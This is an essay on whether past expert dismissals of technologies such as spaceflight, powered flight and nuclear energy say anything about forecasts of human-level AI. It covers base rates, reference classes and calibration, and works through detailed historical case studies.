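# How often technologies judged unlikely have arrived, and what that says about forecasting human-level AI

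## The argument from past dismissals, and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, and some people doubt it will arrive at all. One way to weigh these doubts is to check whether similar doubts about earlier technologies turned out to be right.

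Eminent scientists called powered flight, atomic energy and space travel hopeless shortly before other people achieved them. In its simplest form, the argument from this history is that confident claims that human-level AI is impossible or far off deserve little trust, even from eminent people.

The argument is older than AI research. P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, used it to defend rockets in 1935, when he reminded readers of his book on space travel that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible too. The reviewer for *Nature* replied that such an analogy might mislead, and thought that this one did. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tells the story in a 1962 chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers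 of AI, made the argument again in their 2025 book, using the Wright brothers as an example, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review that shares the book's title.

### The terms

A *base rate* would help show how much trust a dismissal deserves. It is the share of cases in a defined class in which the outcome of interest occurred within a stated time. An example, with a number in place of x, would be "Of the machines that leading engineers called impossible between 1850 and 1950, x% worked within thirty years." "Experts have been wrong before" is not a base rate, because it includes no defined class, share or time limit. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to count, which in the example is the machines that engineers called impossible. A forecaster who works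 from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand takes the *outside view*.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no class is ever clearly correct, and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. For car accidents, the choice of past data might move an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is much less clear for geopolitical events. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit could be seen as unprecedented or as one instance of something broader. Human-level AI is surely among the least clear cases. Eminent people doubted flight and fission, as they have doubted human-level AI, but it is not obvious how much further the resemblance goes.

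*Arrival* means the first working demonstration of a technology, not its practical or widespread use. The difference can decide whether a forecast about AI counts as right. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative AGI strictly, as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, at scale. A superhuman system that cost far more to run than human workers would be an arrival but would not meet that definition.

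*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A single surprising event therefore can't show that a forecaster who gave it a low probability was poorly calibrated. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he produced one, but when his colleagues pressed him, he said he meant ten percent. Aird (2020) observes in *Failures in technology forecasting* that this may have been a good forecast, with the chain reaction being the one case in ten that happens. Only a larger, fairly chosen set of Fermi's predictions could show whether he was well calibrated.

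### Four kinds of dismissal

A *dismissal* is a recorded judgement that a technology is impossible, impracticable, not worth paying for, or very distant. People who collect dismissals tend to group these four judgements together, though each can be wrong in a different way.

A claim that something is impossible in principle is a claim about nature, and a single success refutes it. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope, which reveals a substance's composition from its light, proved him wrong. Clarke gives this example in a companion chapter, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Such a claim can also fail without any new discovery, if the person making it applies a correct law to a mistaken idea of how the machine works.

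A claim that something is impracticable with known means depends on what is known at the time, so it can be true when made and useless ten years later. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in his case against flying machines, wrote of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and he allowed that a wholly new discovery might change the answer. Charles Babbage's biographer was less careful. Babbage had designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but could not finish it, because nobody could yet machine the parts precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, the biographer wrote that the engine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. The obstacle was real but not permanent, and by the 1940s electronic computers were running on Babbage's principles.

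The same machine was also judged not to be worth its cost. When the British chancellor of the exchequer asked the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, in 1842 what the engine was good for, Airy answered "worthless". A working demonstration does not refute a judgement like that, because a technology can work and still not repay its cost. The judgement stops holding when costs fall or when someone wants the technology for other reasons, usually war. Clarke thought that without war, harnessing atomic energy might have taken most of a century, even after the discovery of fission.

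That leaves "not soon", which can be proved wrong only by when the technology arrives. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". Despite the word "impossible", this was a claim about timing, and because Bush gave no number of years, nobody can say exactly when it became false.

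These distinctions matter because confident doubts about AI can differ in kind from those in the famous stories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance of AGI, in their strict sense, by 2043. They multiply ten conditional probabilities, including 60% for finding the algorithms, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour, 46% for building enough chips and power supply, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. Yet they agree that AGI is possible, and even likely eventually. They are claiming "not soon" and making a judgement about cost, so the example of Comte, who said "never", doesn't refute them.

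### Clarke, Yudkowsky and Ord

Clarke recalled in a later foreword that his popular book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) grew out of essays for *Playboy* (transcribed in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*). Its two chapters on the "hazards of prophecy" collect and sort failures but do not count them.

Clarke sorts mistaken dismissals into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke's example is Newcomb, who wrote when the means of flight were already at hand. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke's examples are Comte and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who mocked the idea of atomic power before anyone had discovered fission. Clarke considers failures of imagination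 less blameworthy. They are also harder to catch, because a contemporary who knew the field could in principle have found a failure of nerve by checking the reasoning, but checking Rutherford's reasoning would not have revealed fission.

Clarke draws what he calls Clarke's Law, later the first of three, from Rutherford's case: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. The law is partly a joke, since Clarke counts physicists over thirty as elderly, but taken literally it is a statistical claim that most such verdicts of impossibility turn out false. Elsewhere Clarke goes further and claims that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough". This claim sets no date and is hard to disprove, because a technology that never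 arrived might not have been desired enough.

Yudkowsky uses some of the same history differently in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In Yudkowsky's reading, the students had enough evidence to react but didn't feel permitted to, because each looked to the others to see whether alarm was called for and saw people trying to look calm. A fire alarm makes the danger common knowledge, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicts that, until a human-level AI is actually running, there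 will be no equivalent sign that everyone accepts as meaning it is ten, five or two years away.

Yudkowsky cites flight and fission as evidence that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright later recalled that, two years before he flew, he had said flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky does not take such forecasts as a sign that a technology is near, since people also called flight decades away when it really was. He argues that "far off" usually expresses a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. If so, we can learn very little from such a forecast about when the technology will arrive.

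He also gives reasons that don't depend on famous cases. Progress depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge of a field will tend to think the goal is further off than it is. Tools also improve. He asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go to find a time when everything the research community could do with neural networks would take one graduate today a week, and the most common answer was five. So a researcher who judges how far off the goal is by how hard the work feels now is using the wrong measure.

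He also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. From the floor, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test on which systems then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a system had scored as much as 70%, which was closer to the predicted limit but still below it. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the long timelines rested on no model of progress. One silence at a conference is weak evidence for that, though the question is a good one. He said that neither he nor anyone else could date AGI's arrival, and he did not claim that it was near.

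The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, uses the Wright, Fermi and Rutherford stories for a more modest purpose. In the passage that Aird quotes, Ord grants that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". In an extract that Nautilus published, his case that AGI may come starts from a 2016 survey rather than from these stories. AI researchers in that survey gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outdo human workers at every task, and more cheaply, by 2061. Speaking to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, Ord put the chance of something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at one in five, which makes 10% overall. If a sceptic persuaded him to lower the 50% to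 5%, the chance of humanity losing control of its future this way would still be 1%, which few people would call negligible. Even if such dismissals are usually right, they are a poor reason to ignore the matter when the stakes are this high.

### What the argument has to establish

"Experts have been wrong before" can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last: that dismissals can be wrong, that they are often wrong, or that a dismissed technology is likely to arrive soon.

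One solid example proves that dismissals can be wrong, which is most of what Ord needs if the stakes are as high as he thinks. Clarke's Law asserts outright that they are often wrong, which is a claim about a proportion. For a dismissed technology to be likely to arrive soon, a high proportion would have to arrive within a short, stated time. None of the three writers says this about dismissed technologies in general, but readers can easily infer it because the technologies in their stories did arrive, usually within a few years. Even if dismissals are often wrong, it does not follow that dismissed technologies are likely to arrive soon. If an expert says "not for two hundred years" and the technology arrives after ninety, the expert was wrong, but the technology still did not arrive soon.

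There is a further trap in the word "often". The share of arrived technologies that experts had dismissed is one quantity. The share of dismissed technologies that arrived is another, and only this one is the base rate that a forecaster wants. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(arrived, given dismissed) = P(dismissed, given arrived) × P(arrived) ÷ P(dismissed)

The share of successful technologies that experts had dismissed can differ greatly from the share of dismissed technologies that succeed, as an invented example shows. Suppose inventors propose 1,200 technologies and experts dismiss 1,000 of them. Within fifty years 25 of the 1,200 arrive, including 20 that the experts had dismissed. The experts had then dismissed 80% of the technologies that arrived, but only 2% of the technologies they dismissed arrived. Now suppose the experts had dismissed only 25 of the 1,200, including the same 20.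 A history of invention would contain the same 20 mistaken dismissals in both cases, but the base rate, meaning the share of dismissed technologies that arrived, would now be 80%.

Clarke, Yudkowsky and Ord take their famous cases from the 20. Someone who hears an expert dismiss human-level AI today does not yet know whether it belongs with the 20 or the rest, so they need to know how many are in the rest.

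## Crewed spaceflight: what was said and what happened

Crewed spaceflight arrived on 12 April 1961, when the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth once. In July 1969 Apollo 11 landed two Americans on the Moon. Clarke took many of his examples from people who had said that spaceflight would not happen. Some of them made physics errors that a good student could find. The best-known remark, "utter bilge", was mostly a complaint about money. The astronomer who supposedly called space travel "bunk" may never have said so.

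### The theory and the editorial of 1920

Engineers had the theory of spaceflight before most of the sceptics wrote. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach and proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark College in Massachusetts, did similar calculations and tested small rockets, and the Smithsonian Institution published his report. In it he calculated how heavy a rocket must be at launch to send one pound clear of the Earth's gravity. He suggested proving that it had got there by aiming flash powder at the dark face of the new Moon and watching for the flash through a telescope. Gruntman's *Robert H. Goddard Story* describes how newspapers seized on this passage, so that the public came to know the project as the "moon rocket".

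On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* printed an unsigned comment on Goddard. As the technology site Motherboard points out, the writer was willing to believe that a rocket could lift instruments high into the atmosphere, but worried about bystanders when it fell. The writer argued that the rocket could not work beyond the atmosphere because its explosions would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

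The writer had the high-school physics wrong. A rocket throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes the rocket forwards with equal force, so the rocket does not need air to push against. Air gets in the way of the escaping gas. Goddard (1921), in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, a reply to his critics, reported that he had measured a greater push at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at normal pressure.

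He also answered a better objection, from a writer in the London *Graphic*, that friction with the air would burn the rocket up. Goddard's rocket would climb slowly where the air was dense, at under 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles. It would reach 6.4 miles per second only above 700 miles, where there is almost no air. He said the real obstacle was a lack of funds.

In a correction printed on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon, the *Times* wrote that it was now "definitely established" that a rocket could work in a vacuum. Gruntman complains that this makes the fact sound like a recent discovery. The paper also credited Isaac Newton, so the wording was surely a joke, but Gruntman is right that nobody had needed to wait for Apollo to know this.

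The editorial is a poor example of expert error, because an anonymous journalist wrote it to criticize an expert. Not all of the press scoffed, either. The Spectator (1924) suggested taking a moon rocket a little more seriously, since the Smithsonian was backing it. The American astronomer William H. Pickering is a better example of a scientist's scorn. He told a magazine in 1927 that the only feasible way to get to the Moon was through the eyepiece of a good telescope.

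Work on spaceflight continued through the 1920s. In 1923 Hermann Oberth, a physicist from Transylvania, published a book arguing that existing science was enough to build a machine that would leave the atmosphere. He thought later versions could carry people and might be worth building within a few decades. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket on 16 March 1926, and it rose 41 feet. In 1929 Herman Potočnik, who had trained as an engineer in Austria, published a book on spaceflight in Berlin under the name Noordung. NASA later issued it in English as *The Problem of Space Travel* (Noordung, 1995).

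The German army then took over rocket development. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, reports that on 3 October 1942 a team under Wernher von Braun sent a prototype of the V-2 missile to a height of 56 miles (90 km), and that the head of the programme, Walter Dornberger, announced that the spaceship had been born. The finished V-2 weighed 13 tonnes at launch and had a range of about 350 km, according to *Pioneers of Rocket Technology* (1965), a Soviet collection of early papers. Its top speed was nearly five times that of sound, or about 1.6 km/s, which is about a fifth of the 7.8 km/s at which a satellite moves in low orbit.

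### The rocket equation

Tsiolkovsky's equation shows how hard it is to find the rest:

velocity gain = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The starting mass includes all the propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it), and the final mass is what remains when the propellant is gone. The logarithm appears because a rocket has to lift the propellant it will burn later, so each equal gain in speed multiplies the required starting mass by the same factor.

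A rocket has to gain about 9.4 km/s of velocity to reach low orbit. The orbit itself requires 7.8 km/s, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance during the climb. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. The ratio of the rocket's launch mass to its final mass is therefore e to the power of 9.4/3, or about 23, so a rocket that weighs 23 tonnes on the ground weighs 1 tonne when it reaches orbit. The other 22 tonnes were propellant, and the remaining tonne includes the tanks and engines as well as any payload.

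Reaching orbit is nearly impossible for a single-stage rocket. If tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, 22 tonnes of propellant need 2.2 tonnes of tanks and engines, which is more than the total mass that can reach orbit.

Staging gets round this with the same fuel, by dropping tanks and engines once they are no longer needed. If a 100-tonne rocket has two stages, each supplying half of the 9.4 km/s, each stage needs a mass ratio of only 4.8. The first burns 79 tonnes of propellant and then drops 8 tonnes of empty tanks and engines, leaving a second rocket of 13 tonnes. That one burns a little over 10 tonnes and has 1 tonne of tanks and engines, so about 1.7 tonnes of payload reaches orbit.

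People who left staging out of their calculations concluded that space travel needed a new kind of fuel. *Exploring the Solar System*, a 1950 New Zealand newspaper article, estimated that hotter burning might raise exhaust speeds to two miles a second, about 3.2 km/s. It therefore argued that space travel depended on changing the exhaust gas itself, perhaps to ionised hydrogen, although 3.2 km/s is more than the example above assumes.

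Better-informed writers already knew that the first steps into space could build on the V-2. In *Dawn of the Space Age*, Harper (1946) proposed putting a small rocket of about two tons on top of a slightly enlarged V-2, and noted that this required no new manufacturing processes and no more powerful fuel. Gatland (1947) also started from the V-2 in *Rocket Propulsion*, a series in a magazine for practical mechanics. In 1949 American engineers flew a small rocket on top of a captured V-2, and it climbed to nearly 400 km.

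### Two calculations that Clarke made famous

Clarke reports two attempts to settle the question with numbers. The equation makes it possible to check both.

The first is by A. W. Bickerton, a retired professor of chemistry who had taught Rutherford. As Clarke quotes him, Bickerton argued in 1926 that a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second to escape the Earth, and that a gram at that speed has an energy of 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could name, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. Even with nothing to carry, the explosive would have only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, so he called the scheme "basically impossible". *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column, made a similar argument in 1935. It gave the same speed, put the energy at 15,000 calories, and reported that experts knew of no suitable propellant.

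Bickerton's arithmetic is right. Seven miles a second is about 11.27 km/s, and half the mass times the square of the speed gives 63,450 joules for one gram, or roughly 15,200 calories. His mistake was to assume that every gram of explosive had to escape. A rocket burns its explosive on the way and leaves it behind, so only the payload needs the full 15,180 calories per gram.

By his own figures, if all 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be about 3.5 km/s. The rocket equation then gives a mass ratio of about 24 for reaching 11.27 km/s, so 23 grams of nitroglycerine could send one gram out of the Earth's gravity. The nitroglycerine would release 34,500 calories, of which 15,180 would go to the escaping gram and the rest to the exhaust. A real engine would waste some of the energy, and the climb would take extra energy. If only half the energy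 reached the exhaust, the ratio would rise to about 90, which would make for a poor rocket but far from an impossible one. Hydrogen and oxygen would be a better choice than nitroglycerine anyway, because they hold more than twice the energy per gram.

The second calculation is by J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer. According to Clarke, Campbell worked out in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back, a ratio of about two billion to one. Clarke put the true figure, very roughly, at one ton per pound, or about two thousand to one. Apollo's ratio was lower still, at roughly 600 to one, since the Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and the capsule that came home weighed about 5 tonnes.

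An estimate of the mass can be wrong by a factor of a million without any error in arithmetic, because the mass grows exponentially with the assumptions. Landing on the Moon and returning takes a velocity gain of about 18 km/s if the capsule uses the Earth's atmosphere to brake. The table below starts from that figure and adds pessimistic assumptions one at a time. These assumptions are illustrative, and Campbell's may have been different.

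| Assumption | Velocity gain | Exhaust speed | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air braking on return, good liquid fuel | 18 km/s | 3 km/s | about 400 |
| The same trip with half the exhaust speed | 18 km/s | 1.5 km/s | about 160,000 |
| Engines also do the braking on return | 29 km/s | 1.5 km/s | about 250 million |
| A slow climb wastes another 3 km/s | 32 km/s | 1.5 km/s | about 1.8 billion |

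None of Campbell's steps is absurd on its own, but together they lead to his answer. Someone in 1941 could have found fault with each of them, which is why Clarke classes the case as a failure of nerve.

Other calculations from the period were more accurate than the conclusions people drew from them. Time's *Interplanetary Travel*, published soon after the war, reported that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen to escape the Earth. That is a mass ratio of 81, which fits an exhaust speed of about 2.5 km/s, a fair value for the time. *Time* took the figure to mean that prewar energy sources could "barely do it", and looked to uranium instead. Apollo went to the Moon on chemical fuels alone, mainly kerosene and hydrogen burned with oxygen, with some storable fuels for the spacecraft's own engines.

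In 1938 an Australian professor, A. D. Ross, described a British Interplanetary Society plan for a 5,000-ton moon ship with a 20-ton cabin. Three successive charges of liquid oxygen and hydrogen would drive it. A newspaper headlined its report *Just Moonshine*. The Saturn V also had three stages, burned hydrogen in the upper two, and was somewhat lighter. But Ross put the price at £20 million, which was far too low.

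### "Utter bilge"

Price is also central to the most famous dismissal of spaceflight, which the English astronomer Richard Woolley made after twenty years of scepticism. In 1936 he reviewed Cleator's book for *Nature* and wrote that rockets into space raised difficulties "of so fundamental a nature" that the idea was "essentially impracticable". The V-2 made this engineering judgement look weak within a decade.

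In January 1956 Woolley landed at London Airport to take up the post of Astronomer Royal, and reporters asked him about interplanetary travel. According to Time's *Utter Bilge?*, he called it "utter bilge", said he doubted anyone would ever "put up enough money" for it, and asked what good it would do. *Reaching for the Stars*, Watson's short history of the British Interplanetary Society, quotes his next remark, that the same money spent on "first-class astronomical equipment" would teach us much more about the universe. Later writers usually quote the "bilge" remark and leave out the rest of his answer.

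There is some doubt about what Woolley called bilge. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, wrote approvingly on 6 January that Woolley had applied the word to "all this talk of interplanetary travel". In 1995 two readers, J. A. Terry and John Rudge, wrote to *New Scientist* that they had heard the remark on the radio. They remembered that Woolley said "All this talk about space travel is utter bilge, really", and that he added that putting a man on the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Mike Dworetsky of University College London gives nearly the same words in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, and adds that Woolley knew about the plans for small satellites.

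The column by Pharos appeared within days, so the readers' memory of "all this talk" is probably accurate. The comparison with a major war rests on recollections from decades later. But *Time* printed Woolley's remark about money that same month, so there is little doubt that his main objection was that space travel was not worth the price and that nobody would pay it.

*The benefit of hindsight* (2016), a blog post on notorious predictions, estimates that Apollo cost about $109 billion in 2010 dollars, or 11% of the cost of the Vietnam War. On those figures, Woolley's estimate was too high by a factor of nine, if Vietnam is the kind of war he had in mind. The enthusiasts' estimate was too low. According to a postwar report by Time, they asked for $4 billion and an engineering effort like the one behind the atomic bomb. Apollo cost about $25 billion in the money of its day, several times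 their figure even after adjusting for inflation.

Woolley was right that going to the Moon would be very expensive, but wrong that nobody would pay for it. President Kennedy asked Congress for the money in May 1961. Dworetsky says Woolley's only failure of vision was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much for prestige in the Cold War. *The benefit of hindsight* argues that Apollo would probably have failed if it had begun a decade or more later, when Americans had lost their appetite for such projects. Nobody can test that claim, but the date of the Moon landing did depend on more than the rocket equation.

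The cost of going to the Moon was also irrelevant to the first crewed flight. The Soviet Union launched both Sputnik and Gagarin on versions of a rocket it had built to carry nuclear warheads, and the army had already paid for most of it. Woolley's objection in 1956 was to a Moon programme that a government would have to fund for its own sake. A landing could not settle whether such a programme was worth the money, because that is a question of values. The Adam Smith Institute repeats a story that Woolley answered "It depends what you mean by utter bilge" when reporters asked him after Sputnik whether he stood by his words.

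### "Space travel is bunk"

According to the usual story, Harold Spencer Jones, Woolley's predecessor as Astronomer Royal, said "space travel is bunk" two weeks before Sputnik was launched on 4 October 1957. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* prints the line without a source and describes him as Astronomer Royal at the time, though he had retired at the end of 1955. The Royal Astronomical Society of Canada says there is no evidence that he said it. Dworetsky thinks the story is a garbled version of Woolley's remark, attributed to the wrong man and dated to the wrong year.

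No printed report of the remark from September 1957 has turned up. The earliest known source is *New Scientist* of 17 September 1959, which attributed it to Spencer Jones while he was still alive. That makes the quotation harder to dismiss as a much later invention, but a report published two years after the event is weak evidence for the exact wording and date.

Two much better sourced statements show what Spencer Jones thought. In June 1953 Reuters' *Interplanetary Travel* reported his views on a book by von Braun and other rocket scientists, who planned a space station and believed that people could leave the Earth in about ten years. Spencer Jones agreed that interplanetary travel was "a practical possibility" from the scientific and engineering points of view. But he thought the enthusiasts were too hopeful, and wrote that half a century "would not be an unduly long time".

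By 1957 he had become gloomier. In a *New Scientist* editorial of 10 October, six days after Sputnik, he wrote that "generations will pass before man ever lands on the moon". He added that anyone who did land there would have little hope of getting back. Twelve years later two men landed and came home. The editorial is a better example of an eminent astronomer being badly wrong about spaceflight than the disputed line about bunk, because it was published under his name, is dated, and makes claims about timing and safety that events could refute.

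### The people who expected spaceflight

Before the Second World War, believers in spaceflight were a small group with little influence. *The Province of All Mankind* notes that none of the rocket societies between the wars had more than 700 members, and that Goddard kept his distance from the American one for fear of seeming eccentric. The British society was still working on its lunar ship in the summer of 1939, as Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* recounts, but British law barred private tests of liquid-fuel rockets. An outsider in 1935 could have checked the believers' equation, but would otherwise have had trouble telling them from cranks.

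The V-2 changed that. Membership of the British Interplanetary Society rose from 250 in 1946 to 2,500 in 1953. One member, cited in The Spectator (1958), pointed out that the society had been sending qualified scientists to international congresses on spaceflight for seven or eight years, while the press treated the meetings as gatherings of dreamers. In the same month as Woolley's remark, Sir Walter Perkins, a former member of Parliament with an engineering degree, told The Press, in *Inter-Planetary Travel* (1956), that a craft above the atmosphere could perhaps travel at 20,000 miles an hour. That is faster than the roughly 17,500 miles an hour needed to stay in low orbit.

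In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union announced similar plans within days. The journalist I. F. Stone already expected an American satellite within two years, according to Woudhuysen's *Let's go back to the Moon*. By May 1957, four months before Sputnik, opinion had shifted so far that *Going Up*, a review in The Spectator, placed the Astronomer Royal in a "crackpot fringe" for denying what was "practically a fait accompli".

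Informed people could still badly misjudge the date. In December 1957 *Look* magazine cited the "best-informed opinion" that a piloted satellite would come between 1970 and 1980 (Gizmodo, *Space Travel Predictions from Look Magazine, 1957*). In 1949 a lecturer named Wood had made a better forecast, that a first rocket would reach the Moon within ten years (Ashburton Guardian, *Rocket to Moon Forecast*, 1949). But he also told his audience that astronomers knew of plant life on Mars, so his success is little evidence of good judgement. Two weeks after Sputnik, Science News ran the headline *Flight to Moon in 3 Years* (1957). Whether that was right depends on whether the flight needed a crew.

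| Forecaster and year | Event | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberth, 1923 | Rockets that carry people | Perhaps within a few decades | 1961 |
| Wood, 1949 | Rocket to the Moon | Within ten years | 1959 |
| Von Braun and colleagues, 1953 | People leave the Earth | About 1963 | 1961 |
| Von Braun and colleagues, 1953 | Space station | About 1963 | 1971, and much smaller |
| Spencer Jones, 1953 | Interplanetary travel | About half a century | Moon in 1969, no planet yet |
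| Spencer Jones, 1957 | Landing on the Moon | After generations | 1969 |
| Science News, 1957 | Flight to the Moon | Three years | 1959 without a crew, 1968 with one |
| *Look*, 1957 | Piloted satellite | 1970 to 1980 | 1961 |

Most forecasts put the first crewed flight too late, and the one for a large space station was much too early. People reached the Moon in less than the half-century Spencer Jones predicted, but they had not reached the planets by the end of it. Nobody in the table was reliably right, although the people who worked on rockets came closest on the date of the first flight.

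The sceptics who got the physics wrong mostly knew little about rockets. They were a journalist, a chemist and several astronomers, and astronomy does not cover how to build an engine. Vannevar Bush is a partial exception, since he was an engineer whose war research had included rockets. He ruled out an accurate 3,000-mile missile "for many years", but less than twelve years later, in August 1957, a Soviet missile flew about 3,700 miles.

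The specialists' forecasts alone, though, were not enough reason to expect spaceflight. People joined a rocket society in 1933 because they already believed in spaceflight, and they would have forecast it whether or not it was coming. Their case stood out because an outsider could check it. The rocket equation had been in print since 1903, and after 1942 anyone could compare it with a working rocket.

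## Powered flight and nuclear energy

Powered flight arrived on 17 December 1903, when Orville Wright flew for twelve seconds over a beach in North Carolina. Nuclear energy arrived on 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in a squash court in Chicago. Clarke called Newcomb's dismissal of flying machines a failure of nerve and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power a failure of imagination, and the record mostly supports him.

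### Newcomb's case against the aeroplane

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made his case in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb expected critics to remind him of philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. He replied that we can learn little from past wonders about "a wonder long sought and never found". Someone in 1801 trying to imagine the coming century, he argued, would have listed flying machines but not the railway or the telephone, yet it was the railway and the telephone that arrived. He added that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before one of them proved that it cannot be done.

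This is an argument from the outside view. Newcomb turned it into a rule in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), a book of essays that includes a revised version of the *Independent* article. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency of which those predecessors "had no conception". The rule may be sound. Leonardo da Vinci had no conception of a petrol engine, and the Wrights could not have flown without one. But Newcomb asked only whether electricity or steam could drive a flying machine, and did not notice that the new agency had already arrived in the petrol engine, which had been driving cars since the 1880s.

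Newcomb's most serious objection was about size. Because weight grows with volume, doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Each square foot of wing then has to carry twice the load. He concluded that the smallest machines had the best chance, and that the first success would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the *Independent* article, calls this argument the fundamental one.

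The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. If a machine grows without changing shape, the load on each square foot of wing rises in proportion to the machine's length, so its speed must rise with the square root of that length. A machine twice as long must fly 41% faster. The table below starts from an imaginary one-gram machine that flies at walking pace.

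| Length, compared with the first machine | Weight | Load on each unit of wing area | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 g | 1 | 4 mph |
| 2 | 8 g | 2 | 5.7 mph |
| 10 | 1 kg | 10 | 12.6 mph |
| 70 | 343 kg | 70 | 33 mph |

The last row is close to the Wrights' machine, which weighed about 340 kg with its pilot and flew at an airspeed of about 31 miles an hour.

Larger machines must fly faster, which takes more power, and the power needed per kilogram rises with the square root of length. For any given kind of engine, there is therefore a size beyond which the machine can't fly. Newcomb asked where that limit lay and whether a machine within it could carry a person. He did not calculate the limit, and wrote only that we "may well hesitate" before saying yes.

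Earlier in the same essay, Newcomb explained that a tilted plate can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He also mentioned that the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a machine weighing more than three tonnes that rose from its rails when it picked up speed. Both points suggested that a heavy machine could fly, but Newcomb concluded the opposite from Maxim's experiment because Maxim had not followed it up.

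Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that builders could also get around the size problem by changing the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law applied only to machines built "on the same model throughout". Builders don't have to keep to one model, so Newcomb had conceded most of his argument.

His other objections were about materials and safety. In 1901 he wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so the main problem was stiffness, which builders could get from the structure instead of the metal. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had designed bridges, built a glider in 1896 with one wing above the other, joined by struts and diagonal wires. The frame worked like a bridge truss, so it could be made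 of light wood and cloth. The Wrights used the same layout.

Newcomb also could not see how a pilot would land. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage from the *Independent*. He argued that only speed holds the machine up, so it falls as soon as the pilot slows down. He acknowledged that the pilot could tilt the wings more steeply, but objected that this would increase the air's resistance. Pilots do land this way. The steeper angle keeps up the lift while the resistance slows the machine, so it touches down at close to the lowest speed at which it can fly.

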